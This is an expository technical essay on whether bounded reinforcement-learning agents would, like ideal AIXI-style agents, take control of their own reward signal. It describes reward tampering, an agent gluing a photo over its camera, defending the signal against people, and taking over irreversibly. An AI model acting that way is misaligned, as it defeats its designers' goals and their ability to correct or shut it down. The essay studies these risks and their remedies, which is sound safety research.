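# Do bounded agents inherit the conclusion that ideal reward maximizers would intervene in their own reward?

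## The argument about ideal reward maximizers and its six assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers set up the reward to track something they care about, such as the score in a game or the satisfaction of a customer, but the agent receives only the number. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that this gap between the reward and what it is meant to track becomes dangerous in sufficiently advanced agents. They argued that such an agent, if it plans over the long term in a world it has to learn about, would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward and neglect the task its designers intended. This is reward intervention, which other writers call reward tampering or wireheading.

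The argument concerns a near-ideal planner like AIXI, a mathematical agent that no computer can run. Every agent built so far falls far short of AIXI. Some look only a few steps ahead. Others rely on one rough guess about the world instead of weighing every possibility, and many learn their behaviour by trial and error, without explicit planning. Whether the conclusion also holds for these bounded agents depends on which steps of the argument assume a near-ideal planner.

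### Reward, policy and discounting

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. At each time step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, for instance "push the nearest diamond towards the goal". The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives as it follows a policy, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

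Many agents also discount the future, so a reward k steps ahead counts only γᵏ as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight. With γ at 0.9, it keeps about 0.003 percent, so the agent is effectively myopic.

The argument starts with an agent inferring from its own history which actions lead to which rewards. An agent in the real world has to do this because nobody can write a program that specifies how the world works and give it to the agent. In chess or Go, by contrast, programmers can supply the rules. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the 2022 article, Cohen suggests that "optimal control" is a better name for such cases, since reinforcement learning in the full sense involves learning what one's actions do.

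### AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's formal answer to the question of what the best possible reinforcement learner would do if computation cost nothing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces it through a series of papers to a book of 2005. At each time step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

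$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{m-t}r_m\Big]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu(h_{<t})\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$$

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The symbol $\nu$ stands for one candidate environment, a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all candidates. The history $h_{<t}$ contains every action and percept before step $t$. The term $\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$ is the probability of percept $e_j$ in environment $\nu$, given the history $h_{<j}$ and the action $a_j$. Multiplying these terms from the present step to $m$, the last step of the agent's life, gives the probability of one entire future.

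The weight $w_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the agent's current credence in $\nu$. It starts out proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of environments that predicted the past percepts well and lowers the rest.

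The expression in square brackets is the return of a given future, with each reward $r_k$ discounted by $\gamma^{k-t}$. The alternating maxima and sums describe how AIXI plans. It finds the best next action for each possible percept, averages over the percepts by their probability, and repeats this, working backward to the present, where arg max selects the action with the highest expected return.

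The sum over environments has to be innermost, after all the maxima, because the agent must choose its later actions without knowing for certain which environment it is in. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) has the same terms but puts that sum before the later maxima. Taken literally, that version describes an agent that expects to learn the true environment after one step whatever it does, so it would never give up any reward to run an experiment. AIXI itself will give up reward for an action that reveals the true environment, if the knowledge improves its later choices enough. The argument about reward depends on this property.

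*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent for its prior, the starting weights it gives to possible environments, so AIXI is optimal only relative to that prior. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) overstates this when it says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with a nonzero starting weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a counterexample that Jan Leike and Hutter published in 2015, the "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent strongly expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with that prior can follow the policy indefinitely and never discover that this expectation is false. The choice of prior can therefore stop an agent from experimenting even if it has unlimited computation.

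AIXI sums over infinitely many environments and searches all possible sequences of actions. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter calls AIXI's uncomputability its major drawback and constructs a substitute with a time limit t and a program-length limit l. The substitute's computation time is of the order of t × 2ˡ. Even when l is 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

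*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and uses its theory as a partial basis for thinking about less intelligent systems. The square bracket in the rule adds up the reward numbers the agent receives, and no term in the rule refers to the state of affairs those numbers represent.

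### The box and the camera

Cohen's example favors the designers by giving them a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. They point a camera at the box, use character recognition to read the number, and give the agent that reading as its reward. The agent must then learn how its actions change the reward.

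The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward equals the number the box displays under the distal hypothesis, μdist, and the number the camera records under the proximal hypothesis, μprox. Distal means far from the agent's computation, and proximal means near to it. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the history equally well. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

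If μdist is right, an agent gets a high reward by making the world better, since the box is stipulated to measure how good the world is. If μprox is right, the agent can get an equally high reward by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. An agent that considers both hypotheses plausible and expects to run for a long time has good reason to find out which is true.

Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent slides a piece of paper with 0.9 on it in front of the camera. μdist predicts that the next reward will be 0.6, and μprox predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the designers have wired it to receive the camera's reading as its reward, and this result rules out μdist. All reward reaches the agent through this channel, so every experiment in which the signal differs from what it is meant to report will support μprox. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can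 refute" the hypothesis that reward is a matter of the signal.

Reward might instead depend on the number that travels down a wire after character recognition, or on the contents of a memory cell. Cohen groups these with the camera hypothesis in one large class of proximal hypotheses. The ambiguity is hard to train away. One of his interviewers proposed covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent also requires a physical signal, such as a button that the operators press. The agent's observations would then fit a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. He allowed that enough such measures might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and said he would like to see people work on this.

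Once the agent has settled on μprox, it can get more reward by taking control of the signal and keeping it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a plain-language summary of the article, describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human, so it glues a photograph of one over the lens. The summary compares the result to heroin addiction, except that the agent can still plan as well as before. The agent would then deal with anyone who might remove the photograph.

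Once an agent's reward is at its maximum, the agent can only improve the probability that it stays there. In Cohen's example, the chance of full reward over the next million years rises from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. An agent that maximizes expected reward would use energy to get that increase, even by building a defence against comets. For the same reason, Cohen does not expect the agent to stop at quietly rewriting its own memory. If people noticed, they would switch it off the next day, and it would get little reward overall.

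### The six assumptions

Put plainly, the assumptions are these.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as humans do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong prior bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.
4. Experiments that tell the two hypotheses apart are cheap.
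5. Among the policies open to the agent, at least one would succeed in taking control of the reward process.
6. The agent can beat weaker opponents wherever winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent runs the test and then favors μprox. The last two concern whether it can act on the result against people who don't want it to.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do very well, the agent has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what might produce reward, test its guesses, and then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds. A policy that only repeats what worked in earlier games could not do as well. He thinks much economically valuable work is like this, though other researchers dispute that trained agents pursue reward at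 all.

Cohen himself has designed a capable agent that does not rationally weigh the value of learning. His pessimistic agent keeps a set of models that all fit its past observations reasonably well, and it judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. For a sufficiently novel plan, such as covering the camera, some model in the set will predict disaster, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Cohen claims that ordinary progress in the field is likely to produce agents that do weigh the value of learning, unless someone takes care to build a different kind.

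Whether a test is worth running depends jointly on the assumptions about rational learning, prior bias and the reward lost to experiments. Let p be the agent's credence in μprox, g the extra reward per step that control of the signal would bring if μprox is right, n the number of steps that remain after the test, and c the reward lost by testing. Leaving discounting aside, the test is worth running when p × g × n is greater than c. Take g to be 0.3 and c to be 1, the most reward the agent can lose in a single step. At a credence of 1 percent, the test is worth running if more than about 330 steps remain. At a credence of one in a billion, more than three billion steps must remain. An agent with just five steps left would need a credence above two thirds. In Cohen's own example, one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards matter, so testing is a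 waste of effort.

For an agent with AIXI's prior, a hypothesis that takes about 30 more bits to describe than its rival starts at odds of a billion to one against, and 30 bits is not much. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the agent already has to model. Cohen expects the assumption of no strong bias to fail for a chess program. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess requires only a small world, whereas the proximal hypothesis has to describe the planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and the process by which that computer declares a winner. A rational agent would not spend any time on the proximal hypothesis. But if an agent's ordinary work already requires a good understanding of computers and cameras, it has most of the description in place, and adding that reward comes from the camera takes few extra bits.

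How much an agent loses by experimenting also depends on how far ahead it looks. Cohen accepts that the assumption that this loss is small fails for a sufficiently myopic agent, because a test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. He adds that myopic reinforcement learners are in use today, so myopia is a practical way to avoid the argument's conclusion.

The assumption that a successful intervening policy exists is plausible when the agent has many ways to affect the world, but the agent can be designed so that the assumption is false. Cohen has proposed sealing an agent in an enclosure with the one person who reads its text and gives its rewards, and designing it to maximize only the reward that arrives before the person leaves. If the design works as intended, no sequence of outputs lets the agent affect the outside world in time to change that reward. Without such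 an enclosure, the final assumption becomes relevant. People want some of the world's energy for growing food, the agent would use all of it to protect its reward signal, and Cohen thinks a much more capable agent would win that contest.

The argument relies on its last two assumptions largely because its conclusion is so strong. Cohen argues that agents would take over in a way humans cannot reverse, and he doubts that his reasoning applies to agents that are only moderately advanced, since people would shut them down at the first sign of trouble. Reward intervention alone requires less. If nobody is guarding the reward signal, an agent needs only an action that can change it and enough time to collect the resulting reward.

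### Intervention and gaming

An agent can get undeserved reward without intervening in its reward. Everitt and colleagues limit reward tampering to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and exclude what they call gaming. In a boat-racing game discussed in the interview with Hear This Idea, for example, the agent ignores the race and collects items that score points. This is reward gaming, because the scoring code runs as written and the flaw is in what its designers chose to count. By contrast, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could potentially use this bug to maximize the score directly. That would be reward intervention, because the agent would be acting on the reward process itself.

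Everitt and colleagues further divide tampering into changes to the reward function and changes to the information it receives. The Mario bug is an example of the first kind, and the paper in front of the camera is an example of the second.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A designer who had thought harder about the boat race could have written a better scoring rule. Cohen dislikes it when people apply the usual term for such cases, "specification gaming", to his argument, because it suggests that careful specification would be enough. His magic box is already a perfect specification. The problem arises from the camera, and any reward an agent learns from must arrive through some such physical device. An experiment in which an agent exploits a badly written scoring rule is therefore weak evidence about intervention.

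### Where a bounded agent can fall short

Cohen links two of an agent's limits to his assumptions. He says that a short horizon undermines the assumption that the agent sacrifices little by experimenting, and that a sealed enclosure undermines the assumption that a policy for intervening in reward exists. Other links follow from comparing what each assumption requires with what AIXI has and a real agent lacks.

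| Limit | What the ideal agent has | Assumption at risk | How the limit weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A sum over every computable environment and a search of every action sequence | 1 (human-level hypotheses) and 6 (beating weaker opponents) | The agent may never form the proximal hypothesis, or may lose a contest that more search would have won |
| Horizon | Concern for reward over a long life | 4 (cheap experiments) | A test uses up more of the reward that counts, and control of the signal has less time to pay |
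| Inference | Exact Bayesian weights on all hypotheses at once | 3 (no strong bias against μprox) | An approximation may drop μprox, or give it almost no weight, although no evidence has counted against it |
| Policy learning | Direct calculation of the best plan, including the value of information | 2 (rational weighing of learning) | Trial and error strengthens what has already paid, so a test that the agent has never tried may have no pull |
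| Action space | Actions rich enough to reach the reward process | 5 (an intervening policy exists) and 4 (cheap experiments) | No available action may reach the signal, either to test it or to control it |

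## When a result about optimal agents applies to imperfect ones

If its assumptions hold, Cohen and colleagues' argument describes the best plan for a reward maximizer. Real agents rarely find the best plan, and a statement about optimal behavior can carry over to them in several ways that are easy to confuse:

- The optimality claim: the policy with the highest expected return intervenes in its reward.
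- The near-optimality claim: every policy whose return comes close enough to the highest one intervenes.
- The majority claim: most agents of some kind intervene.
- The convergence claim: as agents of some kind improve, with more data, training or computation, their behavior approaches intervention.

The optimality claim does not imply any of the others. Suppose that intervening yields a reward of 100 and the best plan that leaves the reward process alone yields 99.9. The optimal policy intervenes, but an agent can get within a tenth of a percent of the optimum without intervening. An agent whose learning method never discovers the intervention could stay at 99.9 however long it trains, and so could most agents of its kind.

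### How close to the optimum an agent must be

How much of the result carries over to an imperfect agent depends on how much more return the best intervening plan earns than the best honest plan. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so a given plan always earns the same return. Let V* be the return of the best intervening plan and Vₕ the return of the best honest plan. The reward advantage of intervening is Δ = V* − Vₕ, which is positive here. The agent's shortfall, ε, is V* minus its expected return.

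The agent may choose between plans at random. Let q be the probability that it picks an intervening one. Intervening plans earn at most V* and honest plans at most Vₕ, so

$$V^*-\varepsilon\;\le\;qV^*+(1-q)V_h\;=\;V^*-(1-q)\Delta$$

It follows that (1 − q)Δ is at most ε, and therefore

$$q\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

If the best return is 100 and the best honest return is 90, Δ is 10. An agent with a shortfall of 2 averages 98, which requires intervening at least 80 percent of the time. A shortfall of 10 or more doesn't show whether the agent intervenes. It might be honest, or it might intervene clumsily and waste most of the benefit. Some learners fall short because they tamper where honest work would earn a higher return.

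The shortfall here is in reward received, so "near-optimal" is a stricter standard than it sounds. An agent that does its intended task perfectly and never intervenes in its reward signal earns 90 out of a possible 100, a shortfall of 10. Skill at the task is therefore no evidence that an agent's shortfall is below Δ.

### Chance in the environment

The simple form of the bound fails when rewards depend on chance. Suppose honest work yields 100 or 80 with equal probability, and the agent learns which before deciding whether to intervene. Intervening always yields 100. The best honest policy averages 90, so Δ is still 10. But a policy that intervenes only when honest work would yield 80 averages 100. Its shortfall is zero and it intervenes in half of all runs, whereas the deterministic formula would give 100 percent.

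A looser bound does hold. Let B be the most that an agent can gain, at any point, by intervening instead of carrying on honestly from there. Now take the agent's policy and replace every intervention with the best honest continuation. This costs at most q × B in expected return, and the result is an honest policy, so it earns at most Vₕ. Rearranging gives

$$q\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta-\varepsilon}{B}$$

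In the example, B is 20 because intervening after bad luck turns 80 into 100. An agent with no shortfall must intervene at least 50 percent of the time, and one with a shortfall of 2 at least 40 percent. If intervention helps mainly in rare emergencies, B can be many times larger than Δ, and the guaranteed probability of intervention is then small. An agent with a shortfall below Δ must still intervene sometimes, because no honest policy earns as much as it does.

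### Good on average, bad where it matters

Applying either bound requires knowing the agent's shortfall in the particular environment where it could intervene. Developers usually have other information, such as an average score over many tasks. An agent tested on a thousand tasks with returns between 0 and 1 could have an average shortfall of 0.01 because it got perfect returns on 990 tasks and zero on the other ten. If intervention is possible only in those ten, the average doesn't show whether the agent would intervene.

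The same problem affects theoretical measures of intelligence that average performance across environments. An agent's shortfall in an environment with weight w can be as large as its average shortfall divided by w. Under AIXI's prior, an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 there, the average shortfall would have to be below one in ten million.

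Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give an extreme case with 99.9 percent of the weight on an environment where the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward or no reward forever. Any agent that gets this action right scores above 0.999 overall, whatever it does in the other environments.

An agent's reward advantage and its shortfall also have to be measured from the same time step. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by using a lookup table of AIXI's responses to every possible history for the first k steps, then repeating one arbitrary action forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps carries less than 0.005 percent of the total weight, so an agent whose table covers those steps scores nearly the same as AIXI from the first step. Its shortfall measured from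 step 1,001 could still be enormous.

### Optimal according to which prior

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy and any small threshold δ, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the expected return is above δ. Like AIXI's usual prior, this one gives every computable environment some weight.

The construction starts with an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The new prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of δ/2. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows the policy, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. Any departure then has an expected return of at most δ/(1 + δ), which is less than the agent expects from continuing to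 follow the policy.

The chosen policy could be "do the task and leave the camera alone", in which case an AIXI with δ at 0.01 that expects a return of 0.6 from its work would never cover the lens. The policy could also be to cover the lens at the first opportunity. So even the claim about optimal agents depends on the prior, which is why Cohen and colleagues need to assume that the agent has no strong bias against the proximal hypothesis.

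Experience may not correct such a bias, because AIXI's value estimates are guaranteed to converge to the truth only for the policy it follows. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which leaves the agent too little time to explore before it must start collecting reward.

The researchers who constructed these priors regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. One could require that short programs translate between the prior's programming language and some reference language, but the choice of reference language would then be arbitrary. Limiting the agent's computation doesn't remove the dependence on the prior either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from taking any action at all.

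### Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI

If a program could approximate AIXI to any desired precision, the near-optimality claim would apply to something people can build. How closely a program can approximate AIXI depends on a distinction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). A program can approximate an estimable quantity to any precision chosen in advance. For a limit-computable quantity, a program can produce approximations that converge on it, but there is no way to tell how close the latest one is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that AIXI's exact choices may be a full level harder to compute than limit-computable quantities, though approximately optimal choices are easier.

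AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute removed this mismatch with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold in question. In this example, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

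An AIXI equipped with such an oracle, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. They add that reflective AIXI is still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence. Someone running the algorithm could not tell how close its current choices were to reflective AIXI's, and so would have no known shortfall to put into the bounds. Evidence about actual programs has to come from running them, as researchers have done with cruder approximations of AIXI.

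Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, plans one step ahead instead of searching through long plans. Like AIXI, it weighs hypotheses about its environment, but it also weighs hypotheses about its own policy. For each available action, it predicts the return from taking that action now and then behaving as it expects to behave. It takes the action with the highest predicted return.

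This can matter for an intervention that takes more than one move. Say the agent has to pick up a sheet of paper and then hold it in front of the lens. Picking up the paper is worthwhile only if the agent expects to hold it up afterwards. If it has always put paper back on the desk, its self-model may predict that it will do so again. Then it has no reason to pick up the paper, and it never finds out what it would have done next.

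Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI's behavior. This follows from a theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that agents planning a fixed number of steps ahead need not converge to the far-sighted optimum. Catt and colleagues' results had suggested that Self-AIXI would converge, but they assumed that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers, without showing that such a set of policies exists. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct one, but left open a further technical condition, about how the agent behaves away from its usual course, which nobody had shown to hold in any case. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a positive result without that condition, for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random.

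### A convergence result, and its limits

*A Model-Free Universal AI* is mainly about a different agent, AIQI, which comes closest to supporting the convergence claim. AIQI has no model of its environment and does not plan. It predicts the return that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any ε above zero, one can choose its settings so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε in every environment of a given class. This guarantee requires the agent's hypotheses about its returns to include the true one, which is hard to ensure because those returns depend on the agent's own predictions. AIXI has no such guarantee across all computable environments. In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any ε below 1/4, where 1 is the highest possible return, every deterministic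 policy fails to meet this bound in at least one of those environments.

Combined with the bound for environments that involve chance, this implies that AIQI must eventually have a positive probability of intervening if the reward advantage of intervening stays above ε by some margin. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent can satisfy a weaker criterion of the same type by walking into a trap, where the best available return may be terrible but is easy to achieve. Suppose one of AIQI's random actions knocks the camera, and its operators respond by moving the camera permanently out of reach. From then on, no intervening plan exists, and honest work is as good as anything else the agent can do.

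Another method, Thompson sampling, reaches the optimum without purely random actions. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues use it because, unlike ordinary Bayesian agents, it is asymptotically optimal in very general classes of environments. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a credence of 1 percent would act on that hypothesis about once in every hundred draws. It would do so whether or not the information gained was worth the reward lost, so the convergence claim can hold for an agent that does not weigh the value of information rationally.

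### A precedent from research on power-seeking

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for optimal agents. They found that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the result does not depend on optimality and extended it to a wide range of imperfect agents.

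They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and survival offers the best outcome in four of them. An agent that minimizes utility also survives in four of the six, as does an agent that usually picks the better outcome but sometimes errs. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, favors survival in two cases, is evenly split in four, and never favors death. Each type of agent favors survival more often than death because survival includes two of the three outcomes.

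The general condition is retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its setting leads it to favor A, reshuffling which outcome gets which utility can make it favor B. Suppose also that n different reshufflings do this, and that no two of them ever produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings. Then among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, those that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to one, because each setting that favors A has n settings of its own that favor B.

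Turner and Tadepalli show that this covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples include maximizing, minimizing, satisficing, choosing the best of k random options, and quantilizing, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of options. It does not cover an agent that always walks into the ghost regardless of its setting.

The result holds for most settings, so it does not establish that any particular agent with a particular utility function seeks power.

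Reward intervention generally does not meet the condition. Outcomes with intervention would have to outnumber those without it, and there are usually many more ways to leave a camera alone than to take it over. Reshuffling the utilities also removes a feature that Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on, which is that covering the lens yields high reward because the designers wired the reward to the camera. If covering the lens yields 0.6 and some honest plan yields 1, the utilities describe a machine whose reward is wired differently.

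Whether a bounded agent intervenes in its own reward can depend heavily on its decision rule. For example, an agent might have 100 plans, of which 99 are honest and yield a reward of 0.6 each, and one intervenes in the reward and yields 1.

| Decision rule | Probability of intervening | Expected return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best plan | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Choose the best of 300 random draws | 95% | 0.980 | 0.020 |
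| Choose at random from the top tenth | 10% | 0.640 | 0.360 |
| Choose the best of 10 random draws | 9.6% | 0.638 | 0.362 |
| Choose at random among plans worth at least 0.5 | 1% | 0.604 | 0.396 |
| Choose the worst plan | 0% | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers every rule in the table. For these hundred plans, it favors the honest ones because there are 99 of them. The shortfall bound gives the right answer in each row. When Δ is 0.4, a shortfall of 0.02 implies intervention at least 95 percent of the time, while a shortfall of 0.396 implies it at least 1 percent of the time.

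The theorem fits a later stage of Cohen and colleagues' argument better, where the agent gathers energy and stops people from switching it off. Staying switched on and holding resources keep many outcomes reachable, so the count can favor them for a wide range of goals, including goals unrelated to a reward signal.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture, but do not prove, that if a decision procedure approaches a limit with these tendencies as it runs longer, then under mild conditions it will have them after some finite time. The corresponding step is easier for reward intervention, because an agent whose return approaches the best attainable must at some point have a shortfall below Δ.

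But the agent's return may never get that high. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a reinforcement learner from 2015, playing the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewards placed in other rooms never affect what it learns. An agent that explores the reward process as poorly could keep a shortfall of Δ or more indefinitely. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because they explore more, but they label this speculation. They also caution that a reward function need not describe the goals of the agent it trains.

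## Wireheading in computable versions of AIXI

AIXI is impossible to run because its rule sums over every computable environment and searches through every sequence of actions. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that instead learns with a class of small models and plans by sampling possible futures at random. Other researchers later used the same planner in simple grid environments where an agent can take over its own reward. These agents still weigh hypotheses by Bayes' rule and choose actions by expected reward, so their behavior is a fairly direct test of what the theory predicts for AIXI.

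### How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts and plans

MC-AIXI-CTW treats its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Each of its hypotheses is a prediction suffix tree, which assigns a probability to the next bit based on the last few bits, called the context. The simplest tree ignores the history. Another might use only the last bit, and a third might also use the bit before it, but only if the last bit was a 1. For each context, the tree counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ of being a 1, which is one half for a context that has never come up.

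There are 458,330 suffix trees that use at most the last five bits, and about 210 billion that use at most the last six. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, computes the exact Bayesian average over all of them without listing them. It stores one large tree of contexts, and at each node it gives equal weight to the possibility that earlier bits make no further difference and the possibility that they do. It then combines these averages from the leaves up to the root, which gives simpler trees higher starting weights. Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path. The agent's own actions count as context, but the program does not predict them.

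This class is far smaller than AIXI's. In a grid environment with five actions, sixteen observations and three levels of reward, one time step takes nine bits, so a tree that uses the last 90 bits covers ten steps. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, claims that the approximation can still largely preserve AIXI's generality. The class covers many patterns in recent bits, but none of its hypotheses describes a camera or a box.

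Exact planning is just as impractical. The same grid environment allows 240 combinations of action and percept per step, so there are about 190 trillion possible futures six steps ahead. The search algorithm that Veness and colleagues introduced, ρUCT, samples a small number of them. One simulation works like this:

1. The planner starts from the agent's current history, with a copy of the agent's model.
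2. It picks an action, trying each one once before it repeats any.
3. It draws a percept at random from the model's predictions and updates the copy as if the agent had really received that percept.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, then plays out the remaining steps with a simple rule, such as random actions.
5. It adds the rewards to its running averages for the actions it took, and restores the original model.

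Once the planner has tried every action in a situation, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average simulated return of action $a$ after history $h$, and $m$ is the search depth. The lowest and highest possible rewards are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $T$ counts how often the planner has visited a situation or tried an action there. The first term favors actions that have done well in simulation, the second favors actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between them. When the simulations end, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

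The planner updates the model inside each simulation, so it can account for what the agent would learn from an action. Veness and colleagues note that ρUCT will therefore select actions that gather information when this raises expected reward, provided that the model class contains the true environment and the planner has enough computation. At least in principle, then, the agent still weighs the value of learning rationally, as Cohen and colleagues' argument requires.

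### The delusion box

The theoretical prediction for these agents comes from a thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which places a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the rest of its environment. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a short program that the box applies to the next percept before it reaches the agent. At first the box passes percepts on unchanged, but the agent can program it to always return a reward of 1.

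Let $P$ be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it yields a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which assumes that the agent would otherwise get perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

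The threshold is two thirds if honest work yields 0.5 on average, and about 91 percent if it yields 0.9. These are upper limits, because the comparison also assumes that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there. An agent that could try the box for one step and then go back to work would need a much lower credence.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its credence in the box is as high as their argument needs. They do not explain how the agent comes to believe in the box, so their prediction is about what an agent does with an option it already knows.

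They expect the same behavior from an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations and from one that tries to predict its observations correctly. They don't expect it from an agent that seeks knowledge, because that agent would learn nothing about the world from a percept it wrote itself.

### The AIXIjs demonstration

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs several variants of AIXI in a web browser. In its standard environment, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and one reward dispenser. The agent loses one point for each move and has a 75 percent chance of receiving 100 points at each step it spends on the dispenser. It observes only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls, so it has to step onto the dispenser to recognize it.

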